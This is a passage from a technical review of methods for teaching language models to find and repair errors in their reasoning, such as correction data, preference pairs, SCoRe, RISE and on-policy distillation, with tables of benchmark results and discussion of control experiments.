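One problem defines f(x) = 1/(2x − 5) and asks for the largest x for which f(f(x)) is undefined. The student had to expand 1 − 5(x − 2.5), but it wrote 1 − 5x and ended up with 5/2. The corrector found and repaired that step, which leads to the correct answer, 27/10. When the student checked its own work, it marked the faulty step as correct, blamed the last step and changed the answer to 1/5.

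The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary solutions | Templates | Templates, then preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.1% | 57.4% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 53.7% | 55.4% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 46.8% | 49.2% | 50.9% | 54.6% |

The preference stage added 7.8 points for Qwen, but 2.8 for Llama and 3.7 for DeepSeek. On GSM8K it added 2.3 to 2.5 points for all three. The smaller differences are not very reliable, because DeepSeek's score after training on ordinary solutions is 49.2% in this comparison and 46.8% in another that looks the same.

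Most of the templates' benefit came from the explanations and the general method. Adding explanations to ordinary solutions raised Qwen's score from 57.4% to 59.7%, and also adding the general method raised it to 60.8%. The labeled blocks accounted for 0.6 points in the full template.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well the students could find and repair errors, the skill that the pairs were meant to teach. They gave the students 500 wrong solutions and had o1-preview judge the corrections. After the preference stage, Qwen found the faulty step in 67% of cases, up from 43%, and repaired it in 46%, up from 12%. Llama's repair rate rose from 8% to 27% and DeepSeek's from 7% to 23%. These gains are large, but the 500 solutions came from the project's own dataset and may overlap with the training pairs. Every solution was wrong, so the test could not show whether the students had become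 more likely to see errors in correct solutions.

If the students could already repair 7% to 12% of errors, a similar share of the rejected texts in the pairs may have been good repairs, which training made less likely. Yang and colleagues compare the preference stage with Reflexion, which prompts a model to reflect but doesn't train it, and with an earlier preference method on a single printed problem. They did not run the basic control of fine-tuning a student on the corrector's texts alone, so the value of the rejected texts is unknown.

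### Why fixed corrections go stale

Because a student's mistakes change as it learns, a fixed set of corrections gradually stops matching them.

Robotics researchers faced this problem long before language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that when a learner copies an expert, its first mistake can put it in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it is likely to make another. Suppose a task has H steps and the learner departs from the expert with probability ε at each. There are H chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to errors on up to H steps, so the expected loss can grow as εH². With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the expected loss is up to 25 steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected loss would be half a step.

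DAgger, the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in response, is the basis of the turn-by-turn training of coding agents described earlier. After each round, the learner retrains on everything the expert has recorded so far, including in earlier rounds. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the training step as

next learner = the π that minimizes Σₛ ℓ(π(s), π*(s)),

where s runs over every situation recorded in any round, π* is the expert, and ℓ measures how far the learner's choice is from the expert's. For correction data, a situation is a question plus the student's latest draft, and the expert's choice is the correction. DAgger keeps its old records, so it is not fully on-policy in Song and Zheng's strict sense.

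DAgger cannot help in every case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method avoids the H² term, even if the learner can query the expert during training. That worst case requires mistakes that nobody can undo, but a corrector can nearly always cross out a bad step in a written solution, so new corrections should usually help. The 16B code student did worse with another student's repairs, which also suggests this.

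### Two failures of supervised correction

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) examines what goes wrong when a model trains on a fixed set of corrections. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered MATH problems and then revised its answers without being told whether they were right. One training set, built with the STaR method, kept only revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another paired each wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. Kumar and colleagues also made a version of each set with added examples in which both answers were right.

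They report the changes as shares of all problems. The last two columns convert these into recovery and harm rates.

| Training data | First answer | After revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right-to-right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong-right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
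| The same, plus right-to-right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the four sets taught the model to repair many more of its mistakes. The wrong-right pairs helped mainly by stopping it from changing right answers to wrong ones. In the last row, the model had learned to leave every answer as it was. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behavior collapse" for when the student learns to write the best first answer it can and then changes it little or not at all.

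The other failure is distribution shift. During training, the model kept getting better at correcting a fixed set of first answers it had written before training, but it got worse at correcting the first answers it was now writing. Testing only on the fixed set would have missed this decline.

These experiments did not use a stronger model to correct the drafts. A stronger corrector would supply better revisions, but the drafts would still come from an earlier version of the student, so distribution shift would probably remain.

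Kumar and colleagues' remedy, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the student's current answers and rewards both the first and second attempts. On its own, that reward could still lead to collapse, because a student can score well by improving its first answer and repeating it. They therefore begin with a stage that improves the second answer while keeping the first answers close to those the student gave before this training. The next stage trains both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first.

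On MATH, revising raised the trained model's accuracy by about 4.4 points and lowered the untrained model's by 11.2, a difference of 15.6 points. In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and correctly got 3.

### Revisions from a stronger model or from the student

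Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, kept the corrector and collected new data in rounds. In each round of their method, RISE, the current student makes several attempts at a problem in a row. For each attempt, the developer obtains a better one, either from a stronger model or by sampling several from the student and keeping the best. The student then trains on

maximize Σₜ log π(ỹₜ | sₜ) · exp(rₜ/τ),

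where ỹₜ is the improved attempt, sₜ is the question with all earlier attempts, and rₜ is 1 if the improved attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. With τ set to 1, a right answer counts 2.7 times as much as a wrong one, and a smaller τ widens the gap. In early tests this favored easy problems, where most attempts were right, so Qu and colleagues now measure each weight against the average for the same problem.

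On GSM8K, Mistral-7B gained 6.6 points over successive attempts after RISE training on only its own data, and Llama-3-8B gained 8.2. GPT-3.5, without this training, gained 4.6 points over five attempts. Mistral-7B's largest reported gain was 23.9 points, presumably with revisions from a stronger model. A stronger corrector therefore seems to help a good deal, and Kumar and colleagues describe RISE's early results without one as minor. Qu and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model's sequences of attempts was not enough, since these contained the stronger model's mistakes rather than the student's.

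Part of these gains may come from voting. Unless a checker is available at test time, RISE takes the most common answer among all the attempts, which tends to raise accuracy even if no attempt corrects another. However, Qu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B was more accurate with RISE than with a vote over the same number of separate first attempts. A more serious limitation is that the prompt between attempts states that the student's last answer was wrong, as the training inputs of An and colleagues did.

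### Scoring every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher model reads it without writing anything. At each position, the teacher has its own probabilities for the next token, and training brings the student's closer to them:

loss = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π*(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each possible token. Suppose the DVD draft has reached "$9 × 50,000". The student assigns probability 0.9 to an equals sign and 0.1 to a minus sign, and the teacher assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. It would be 0 if their probabilities were the same.

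This gives the student far more information than a single mark for the whole answer, and the feedback is always about the student's current work. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies with closed models may not provide. A common alternative is self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees information the student doesn't, such as a correct solution.

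*Beyond Imitation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that arrangement. The paper examined SDPO, a method that gives the teacher a correct answer to the same problem, and measured where the teacher disagreed with the student's wrong answers. On three sets of science questions, the average disagreement per token was greater in the correct opening steps than in the sentence with the first error. Most problems have several good solutions, and the teacher was pulling the student toward the wording and approach of the one it had been given.

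Their own method, ROSD, starts at the first error:

1. The student answers each question eight times. The method drops the question unless some answers are right and some are wrong.
2. For each wrong answer, the same model compares it with the shortest right one. It writes a short idea for fixing the answer and quotes the first wrong sentence.
3. The teacher, again the same model, reads the idea but not the right answer, and scores the student's tokens.
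4. Training masks everything before the quoted sentence. If the quotation doesn't match the student's text, training covers the whole answer.

When an answer is right, the model summarizes the key idea and the teacher scores every token. ROSD uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure disagreement. This divergence is related to KL, but it is symmetric and has an upper limit.

The table shows average first-answer accuracy on four sets of science questions and one of tool use. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question, and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

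| Student | GRPO | SDPO | ROSD | ROSD without the written idea | ROSD without masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.9% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 50.3% | 53.4% | 51.0% | 52.3% |

The written idea mattered more than the starting point for all three students. ROSD beat GRPO by 3.0 points with the 4B student but by only 0.7 with Llama. In longer training, the 4B student's accuracy collapsed on two subjects with SDPO but held steady or rose with ROSD. Zhao and colleagues did not try having a stronger model write the ideas, which would be the closest equivalent to a corrector.

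### What a critique adds to a solution

A short critique can teach a student more than a full solution. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* attributes this to the work of locating an error, which requires comparing the solution with the student's answer to find where they diverge. A model can make this comparison by writing out a critique, but a teacher that only assigns probabilities to the next token never makes it.

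The experiments measured the change in the log-probability of the student's own tokens when the teacher sees extra information:

Δₜ = log P(yₜ | with the information) − log P(yₜ | without it).

Just after an error, Δ should be negative, so that training makes the student's continuation less likely. Δ is measured here in standard deviations from the sound sentences in the same answer. Across three students and three sets of problems, it averaged −0.06 when the teacher was given a reference solution and −0.55 when the teacher was given a critique by GPT-5.2, which had access to the same solution.

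The parts of the critique had different effects. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a full critique gave −0.62, the explanation alone −0.47, and the quotation of the faulty sentence alone −0.16. The quotation did more to help the teacher react in the right place. With the full critique, the teacher's top choice changed to a word like "Wait" or "But" at 24% of the positions checked after an error, compared with 5% when it saw the solution.

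Although these measurements suggest that a solution is nearly useless to a scoring teacher, a small training run did not confirm this. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct trained on 320 of the puzzles, each with four to eight people, and then attempted puzzles with nine to eleven people.

| Training | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques | 56.4% |
| GRPO with reference solutions | 56.7% |
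| Both, critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |
| Both, critiques by the student | 59.3% |

Critiques and solutions helped the student equally, and using both helped more, so adding critiques to solutions looks useful. The solutions evidently taught the student something despite their weak signal. The result is preliminary because the experiment used only one kind of puzzle and 100 training steps.

Developers can use this method with a closed corrector because it needs only the corrector's text. GPT-5 mini wrote the critiques, and the student turned them into a score for each token. Getting these critiques took about a fifth of the training time, mostly spent waiting for GPT-5 mini, compared with 6% when the student wrote them itself. Every critic had the reference solution, so the method still depends on having one.

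### Rewriting one segment

Another drawback of scoring tokens is that the teacher can mark a token as unlikely but never writes out the better step. And if the student starts badly, the teacher must score the later tokens given that bad start, and may even favor tokens that continue it.

In *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the teacher rewrites part of the student's answer. Each teacher is the same size as its student but has had further reinforcement learning. When an answer is wrong, the method selects a sentence containing a token where the student was most uncertain. The teacher reads the answer through that sentence, rewrites the sentence and finishes the solution. If the solution is right, the method keeps the rewritten sentence. In one case, the student had to reach a sum of money using coins and started with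 the largest coin, which led it past the target. The teacher's rewrite used two equal coins.

The student learns to prefer the teacher's sentence r to its own sentence s, using a form of DPO that corrects for their lengths:

margin = (|s| + |r|)/2 × [(1/|r|) log(π(r)/π₀(r)) − (1/|s|) log(π(s)/π₀(s))].

The loss is −log σ(β × margin). Outside the rewritten sentences, the student learns from the teacher's token scores as usual. A weight λ balances the two losses.

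Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42.3% to 45.9% on the programming set Codeforces and from 61.1% to 63.0% on AIME 2025, but lowered it from 90.7% to 89.1% on a set of 500 MATH problems. It also improved the revisions Qwen3-8B made partway through its answers to programming problems. GPT-5.6 judged that up to 70.0% of these revisions fixed an earlier error, compared with 44.6% after ordinary distillation.

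Zhang and colleagues ran the control that *SuperCorrect* lacks, training Qwen3-4B to copy the teacher's sentences without comparing them with its own. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 64.5% with preference pairs to 43.0%, which strongly supports using the pairs, at least in this setting. The method also appears fragile. Accuracy was 54.2% when sentences were chosen at random and 56.9% when the teacher couldn't see the student's sentence, both below the 63.2% from ordinary distillation, which uses no rewritten sentences. A developer who gets one of these details wrong may therefore get worse results than by leaving the method out.

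The results are also sensitive to the training settings. Doubling λ lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2026 from 47.2% to 33.8%. In another run, which used two sentences per answer instead of one, accuracy rose to 45.8% and then fell to 32.7% by the end of training.

The table sets out what each method requires and its main weakness.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed set of checked corrections | The data goes stale, and the student may stop revising |
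| Preference pairs | A better and a worse correction of each error | Some rejected repairs may be right, and fixed pairs go stale |
| Repeated rounds of revision (RISE) | New attempts and better versions of them in every round | The student always hears that its answer was wrong |
| Reinforcement learning on two attempts (SCoRe) | A checker and many new attempts, but no corrector | Without safeguards, the student repeats its first answer |
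| Token scores from a stronger teacher | The teacher's probabilities | The student never sees a better step written out |
| Token scores from the first error (ROSD) | At least one right answer by the student to each question | It skips the questions that the student always gets wrong |
| Token scores guided by a critique | A critic and a reference solution | Weak critics often miss the error |
| Rewritten segments | A teacher that can rewrite steps and score tokens | Too many segments or too much weight on them can ruin training |

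## Better first answers or better repair

Most training results so far are scores for first answers. Scores for revised answers often come from tests where the student revised only drafts already known to be wrong. To find out whether corrections teach a student to repair mistakes, researchers need to measure repair separately and compare the gains with those from a second attempt or additional ordinary training.

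### How to tell the two gains apart

A developer needs three figures for each student.

| Measurement | What the student receives | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | The question | How often it is right without revising |
| Recovery from fixed drafts | The question and a wrong draft, the same for every student | Whether it repairs given mistakes better than another student |
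| Recovery from its own drafts | The question and its own wrong draft | Whether it repairs the mistakes it still makes |

The fixed drafts are necessary because training changes which drafts are wrong. Suppose a student gets 40 of 100 problems wrong, 20 through slips and 20 because they are too hard for it. It can repair half of the slips and none of the rest, so its recovery rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. After training, it avoids 16 of the slips and still repairs half of the remaining four, but its recovery rate falls to 2 out of 24, or 8%. Its skill at repairing slips hasn't changed, as a fixed set of drafts would show. The student's own drafts still matter, because those are what it will have to repair in use. Kumar and colleagues found that a model can get better at correcting old drafts while getting worse at correcting new ones.

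Revising also gives the student another attempt, so it should be compared with a fresh attempt at the same problems with the same token budget. If the student would solve 20% of the failed problems by starting again and solves 30% by revising, only 10 percentage points of the recovery rate can be attributed to having the draft.

The last control is a second student trained on ordinary solutions to the same questions, with the same number of tokens. An and colleagues used this control when measuring first answers. Jiang and colleagues compared how well students repaired their answers after training with and without correction data, but the student that saw corrections also had more training data.

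By a common rule of thumb, these tests need about 1,400 wrong drafts per student to reliably distinguish a recovery rate of 30% from one of 35%. Fewer are enough when both students revise the same drafts.

### Most reflection confirms the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it within the same response. In *First Try Matters*, Kang and colleagues used this behavior to separate first answers from repair. They had a language model mark each place where an answer appeared in a solution, and counted the text between consecutive answers as a reflection. People checked 426 of the marked answers and judged 94% to be correctly marked.

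Kang and colleagues analyzed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

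These shares make repair look rarer than it is, because most first answers were right and left nothing to repair. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing to reflect therefore corrected about a fifth of the answers it would otherwise have got wrong, although a small model decided when to stop and may have caused some of the drop. The analysis also leaves out mistakes that a model fixes before it first states an answer. For example, if a model drops a minus sign and restores it on the next line, the analysis counts this as a good first answer, not a repair.

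To test how reflection in the training data affects a student, Kang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's solutions after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered only 3,405 questions, while the set with the least covered 6,754. But students trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3, even though these students wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. The researchers suggest that students see several ways to solve the same problem in the reflections, but they did not test this.

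Their next experiment is closer to training on corrections. For about 6,000 problems, they collected two solutions by Qwen3-8B, one in which the model stated a wrong answer and later corrected it, and one in which every stated answer was right. They then varied the share of problems for which they trained the student on the solution with the corrected mistake. In the table, "repair" is the chance that the student's next stated answer is right when the current one is wrong.

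| Share with a repaired mistake | Llama, accuracy | Llama, repair | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

There is no trend in any column. Seeing thousands of repaired mistakes made the students no better at repairing their own.

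This is good evidence against simply adding self-corrected solutions to the training data. It is weaker evidence about a stronger model's corrections, because Qwen3-8B made the mistakes, not the student. Also, a solution counted as corrective if it had even one repair, which may have been a small part of a long text. Ye and colleagues got large gains from solutions with retracted mistakes, but they trained their models from scratch, and their best results came from data with errors in about half of the steps.

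Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised the first-answer accuracy of a 7B reasoning model by 7.7 points, while the contribution from reflection rose by only 0.1 points. For a 32B model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kumar and colleagues designed the bonus in SCoRe to prevent this.

### Predicting corrections without using them

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, an October 2026 audit by Qiu and Agarwal of Meta, tests repair more directly. It measures both first answers and recovery from fixed drafts, with controls for the training data.

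The baseline is self-distillation from a frozen copy of the student that is given a worked solution. GPT-5.6-Sol took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, found an error in each, and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The frozen copy was given the instruction and the worked solution, then continued the attempt from just after the error. Qiu and Agarwal kept continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the worked solution, and used the shortest one for each question. They replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the baseline's updates with training on these corrections.

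The students got better at predicting corrections. With full replacement, the typical probability that the 4B student gave to each token of an unseen correction rose from 66% to 70%. The table shows how often the students then reached a right answer. For each student, the first two columns show accuracy on held-out questions, starting from a faulty opening or from the question alone. The third shows average accuracy on five math competitions.

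| Training | 4B, faulty opening | 4B, question | 4B, competitions | 8B, faulty opening | 8B, question | 8B, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 88.0% | 60.4% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Baseline | 93.8% | 89.5% | 60.2% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 63.5% |
| 25% corrections | 92.0% | 90.0% | 58.9% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 62.5% |
| 50% corrections | 89.3% | 91.0% | 56.5% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 62.6% |
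| 100% corrections | 87.7% | 87.2% | 53.2% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 60.1% |

The students trained on corrections all recovered from faulty openings less often than the baseline students did. Compared with no training, full replacement also lowered competition accuracy by 7.25 points for the 4B student and 2.42 points for the 8B student.

Having the student answer from the question alone gives a rough comparison at equal sampling. Before training, the 4B student was right more often when it started from a faulty opening (91.5%) than from the question alone (88.0%). Full replacement reduced this gap from 3.5 points to 0.5. With so few questions, the change could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the student learned to use a draft better.

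A student might be able to make a repair but fail to start one, as DeepSeek-V3 often did until it was given the word "Wait". Qiu and Agarwal tested for this by giving the students the repair instruction. The untrained 4B student then solved 96.5% of the problems, and the one trained only on corrections solved 91.2%. With the first 32 tokens of the correction instead, they solved 91.0% and 85.8%. The trained student did worse both times, so failure to start can't be the whole explanation.

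Two further controls help explain the loss on competition problems. In the first, students trained for just as long on correct solutions that the untrained model had written for the same questions. Their competition accuracy changed by −0.7 points at 4B and +0.9 at 8B, so repeated training on a small dataset did not alone cause the loss. In the second, the 4B student trained on the untrained model's successful recoveries from the same faulty openings, cut to the same length as the corrections. It scored 59.5% on the competition problems, compared with 53.2% for a student trained on the matching corrections. This suggests that the text of the corrections caused the loss.

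A model that already has the solution probably writes unusually direct working, with little of the exploration a student needs when it doesn't have the answer. After full replacement, only 0.2% of the 4B student's competition answers hit the length limit, down from 2.6% before training, which suggests it had learned to stop sooner. GPT-4o's brief comments may have harmed a reasoning model in the same way.

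The frozen copy was also poor at recognizing errors. Qiu and Agarwal gave it 200 pairs of openings at each of three model sizes. One opening in each pair stopped before the first error and the other stopped after it, and the copy had to say whether each was correct so far. Even with the worked solution, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty openings. It judged both openings in a pair correctly 6.5% to 13.0% of the time. (Between 3% and 21% of its replies contained no readable verdict and counted as wrong, so the true ability is somewhat better.)

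In a separate test of 50 faulty openings per model size, the worked solution raised the copy's recovery rate from 48.5–66.0% to 74.5–88.5%. A model that has the solution can evidently recover from an error without being able to report that there was one, perhaps by solving the problem again.

The audit is a limited test of training on a stronger model's corrections. GPT-5.6-Sol located the errors, but a copy of the student wrote the corrections. The held-out sets had 25 questions for the 4B student and 20 for the 8B student, so each question is worth 4 or 5 points. The untrained students already solved 86% to 92% of these questions, which left little room for improvement. The corrections also replaced the usual training, though they could have been added to it. The fall in the 4B student's competition score is more reliable, since it was large and three training runs gave nearly the same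 result.

### Evidence for the value of feedback

*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. Mistral-7B, the student, debated questions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, models with wrong answers reflected on their mistakes, and models with right answers gave them feedback. The student first trained on the right answers from the debates. It then learned to prefer right answers to wrong ones when given the previous round, including the reflections and feedback.

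This student got 34.8% of 325 ten-option physics questions right on its first try. The table shows its accuracy after it revised all its answers, either by reflecting on them or by criticizing them as a teacher would. It also shows the results for students trained without some of the feedback data.

| Data removed from training | After reflecting | After playing the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 37.5% |
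| Reflections | 33.8% | 32.6% |
| Teachers' feedback | 32.3% | 32.0% |
| Both | 31.4% | 31.1% |

One strength of this test is that nobody told the student which answers were wrong, so the improvement from 34.8% already accounts for any right answers it changed to wrong ones. But the improvement is small, at 7 questions for reflecting and 9 for playing the teacher, and the test doesn't include a second fresh attempt for comparison.

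Zhou and colleagues conclude that students trained without the feedback data can't correct themselves effectively. All six of those scores are below 34.8%, but that is the first-answer accuracy of the student trained on everything, and they don't report first-answer accuracy for the other students. A student trained only on right answers, with no preference stage, scored 29.2%. Without feedback data, first-answer accuracy might have been about 31%, in which case revision would have had no net effect on accuracy. Because the experiment measures accuracy after revision, it can't distinguish students that are worse at repair from students that give worse first answers.

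The code experiment by Jiang and colleagues is still the clearest evidence that corrections can teach repair. CodeLlama-7B fixed far more of its failed programs after training with repair data. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Meta audit. CodeLlama-7B could repair very little before training, and it was always told that its program had failed. The Qwen3 students already recovered from most of the faulty openings, and in the main test they received no signal that there was an error.

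Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, report broad gains from correcting a student's solutions to 700 arithmetic problems. In one problem, the student had to work out −(−(50 + 92) × 47 − 30) + 4 − 2. It lost a minus sign, made a slip in the multiplication and got −6,622. A stronger model pointed out the mistakes and rewrote the solution to reach 6,706. The student learned to prefer the rewritten solution to its own, then tried the problem again, for up to five attempts. It also trained directly on the successful solutions.

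The later tests all gave the student a new question and scored its first answer, or the best of ten attempts for the three small competition sets. They did not measure repair. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-7B trained on corrections from Amazon's Nova Premier or DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Before training | Nova Premier | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 85.7% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
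| MATH, 500 problems | 62.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| AIME 2024, ten attempts | 30.0% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, ten attempts | 20.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023, ten attempts | 77.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 40.7% | 53.3% | 40.7% |
| Commonsense questions | 70.8% | 71.8% | 70.8% |

Wang and colleagues report gains on six of the eight tests, but that count uses the better corrector's result on each test. Nova Premier's corrections raised five scores and lowered three, while DeepSeek-R1's raised three, lowered three and left two unchanged. The gain on GSM8K looks reliable because both correctors produced it. The competition results are much less reliable, since one problem is worth about 3 points on AIME.

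A second student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 6.0% to 71.6% on the MATH problems. Most of that gain probably came from learning to put its answers in the required format, which it often failed to do before training. A fairer baseline is the same model trained on Nova Premier's own solutions to the same 700 problems, which scored 58.6% on MATH, 13 points lower than the version trained on corrections. The two versions were almost equal on GSM8K, at 90.5% and 90.1%. The correction method could return to a problem several times, so the two versions may have had different amounts of training.

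The rewritten solutions seem to account for most of the difference on MATH. A student that only copied them, with no preference training, scored 70.4%. This fits the earlier result with code, where a student learned more from repairs of its own work than from the corrector's independent solutions. On GSM8K, however, leaving out preference training lowered the score from 90.1% to 80.4%.

### Shuffled corrections as a placebo

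Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 350 logic problems that involved no calculation. Its GSM8K score rose from 83.1% to 85.6%, nearly half the gain from training on arithmetic problems with the same corrector. So part of the gain from arithmetic may have come from something both datasets share, such as practice in setting out steps or following the answer format.

A placebo can test for such effects. One student trains on real corrections, and another trains on the same corrections shuffled between problems, so the DVD draft might come with an explanation of how Tom's photos were confused with Tim's. Both students see the same number of texts in the same style. If they improve equally, the improvement can't depend on a correction matching the mistake it is supposed to explain.

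Only the explanations should be shuffled, and each repaired solution should stay with its own problem. Otherwise the placebo student learns wrong answers, such as a number of photos for the DVD question, and beating it proves very little. A third student should train without corrections, to show whether the shuffled explanations make the placebo student worse. The experiment in *Critique-Guided Distillation* that used critiques of unrelated problems had most of these features, but its student already scored too well for any difference to show.

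Placebos can also show that content matters. When Qiu and Agarwal gave the frozen copy a worked solution to the wrong problem, its recovery rate was between 41.5% and 53.5%, lower than with no solution. The large benefit of the right solution therefore came from its content.

They got a different result when they removed the solution from the copy that supervised training. In these runs the copy could think at length before answering and the student couldn't. The 4B student was 15.2 points more accurate on the competition problems when the copy didn't have the solution than when it did, and the 8B student was 8.6 points more accurate. The students' gains evidently came from the copy's longer thinking. If they had tested only the copy with the solution, they could easily have credited the solution instead.

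İşcan applied the shuffled placebo to code repair in the study of add-on modules described earlier. İşcan preregistered the study, setting the criteria for success before collecting the results. For the module test, İşcan used 1,964 examples that each paired a programming task and a failed program with a description of the errors, and made a second set by moving each description to a different task. İşcan then trained one module on each set, with the same settings and the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

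To pass, the module trained on real errors had to solve at least four more of the 40 test problems than the model alone, and at least four more than the shuffled version. It solved no more than the model alone and two fewer than the shuffled version, so it failed both criteria.

The real and shuffled modules differed on only four problems. The real module solved one of them and the shuffled module solved the other three. Even if the real module had solved all four, chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, which misses the usual 5% threshold. İşcan also ran only the public tests on the programs, because the hidden tests were reserved for a positive result.

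The test also provides little evidence about repair. The model saw a failed program and its errors only in the last two of its four attempts at each problem. Across the real module, the shuffled module and the model alone, 20 of the 26 successes came in the first two attempts, before the model had seen any errors. A better test would score the fresh and revised attempts separately and use several hundred wrong drafts, which should be practical with models this small.

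## Whether the student learns to reject faulty outputs

Most tests of repair give the student only wrong drafts, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong. To be a good reviewer, a student trained on corrections in one domain must flag faulty answers unlike those in its training data and still accept sound ones.

Learning to reject faulty outputs involves four kinds of transfer, and a student could manage some without the others. The student in the table has trained on corrections like the one for the DVD draft, which left out the cost of making the film.

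| Transfer | What the student would have to do |
|---|---|
| Across error types | Flag a reversed sign as well as a missing cost |
| Across subjects | Flag a false step in a medical diagnosis |
| From other models' outputs to its own | Notice a missing cost in an answer it is writing |
| From flagging to acting | Repair or withdraw an answer it has flagged |

The ability to reject faulty drafts is hard to transfer to the student's own output. Most correction data presents the draft as part of the input, even when the student wrote it, but in use the student would have to detect the mistake while generating its answer.

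### A student that rejects everything

Accuracy on faulty answers alone is misleading, because a student can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose a test contains 85 faulty answers and 15 sound ones. A student that rejects all 100 catches every error and gives the right verdict 85% of the time, but is useless as a reviewer. Real test sets can be this lopsided; *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a set of 16 research-level proofs, 13 of them flawed.

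*Hard2Verify* (2025) uses a better score, balanced F1. If s is the share of sound answers that the student accepts and f is the share of faulty answers that it rejects, then

balanced F1 = 2sf/(s + f).

Rejecting everything makes s zero, so the score is zero. Accepting everything also scores zero.

When most answers are sound, a student with a good balanced score can still raise mostly false objections. Suppose it reviews 900 sound answers and 100 faulty ones. If it rejects 90% of the faulty answers and 40% of the sound ones, it raises 90 justified objections and 360 false ones. Its balanced F1 is 72%, but only one in five of its objections is right.

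Current models can behave much like the student that rejects everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check AI agents' work. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to fool them but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. All 19 models were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 62.1 out of 100.

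The checking procedure can greatly affect how accurately a model finds faults. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged agents' work against 2,586 criteria. With one procedure, it caught 86% of the unmet criteria, but 62% of its objections were wrong. With another, it caught 97%, and only 6% of its objections were wrong.

### Locating errors and repairing them

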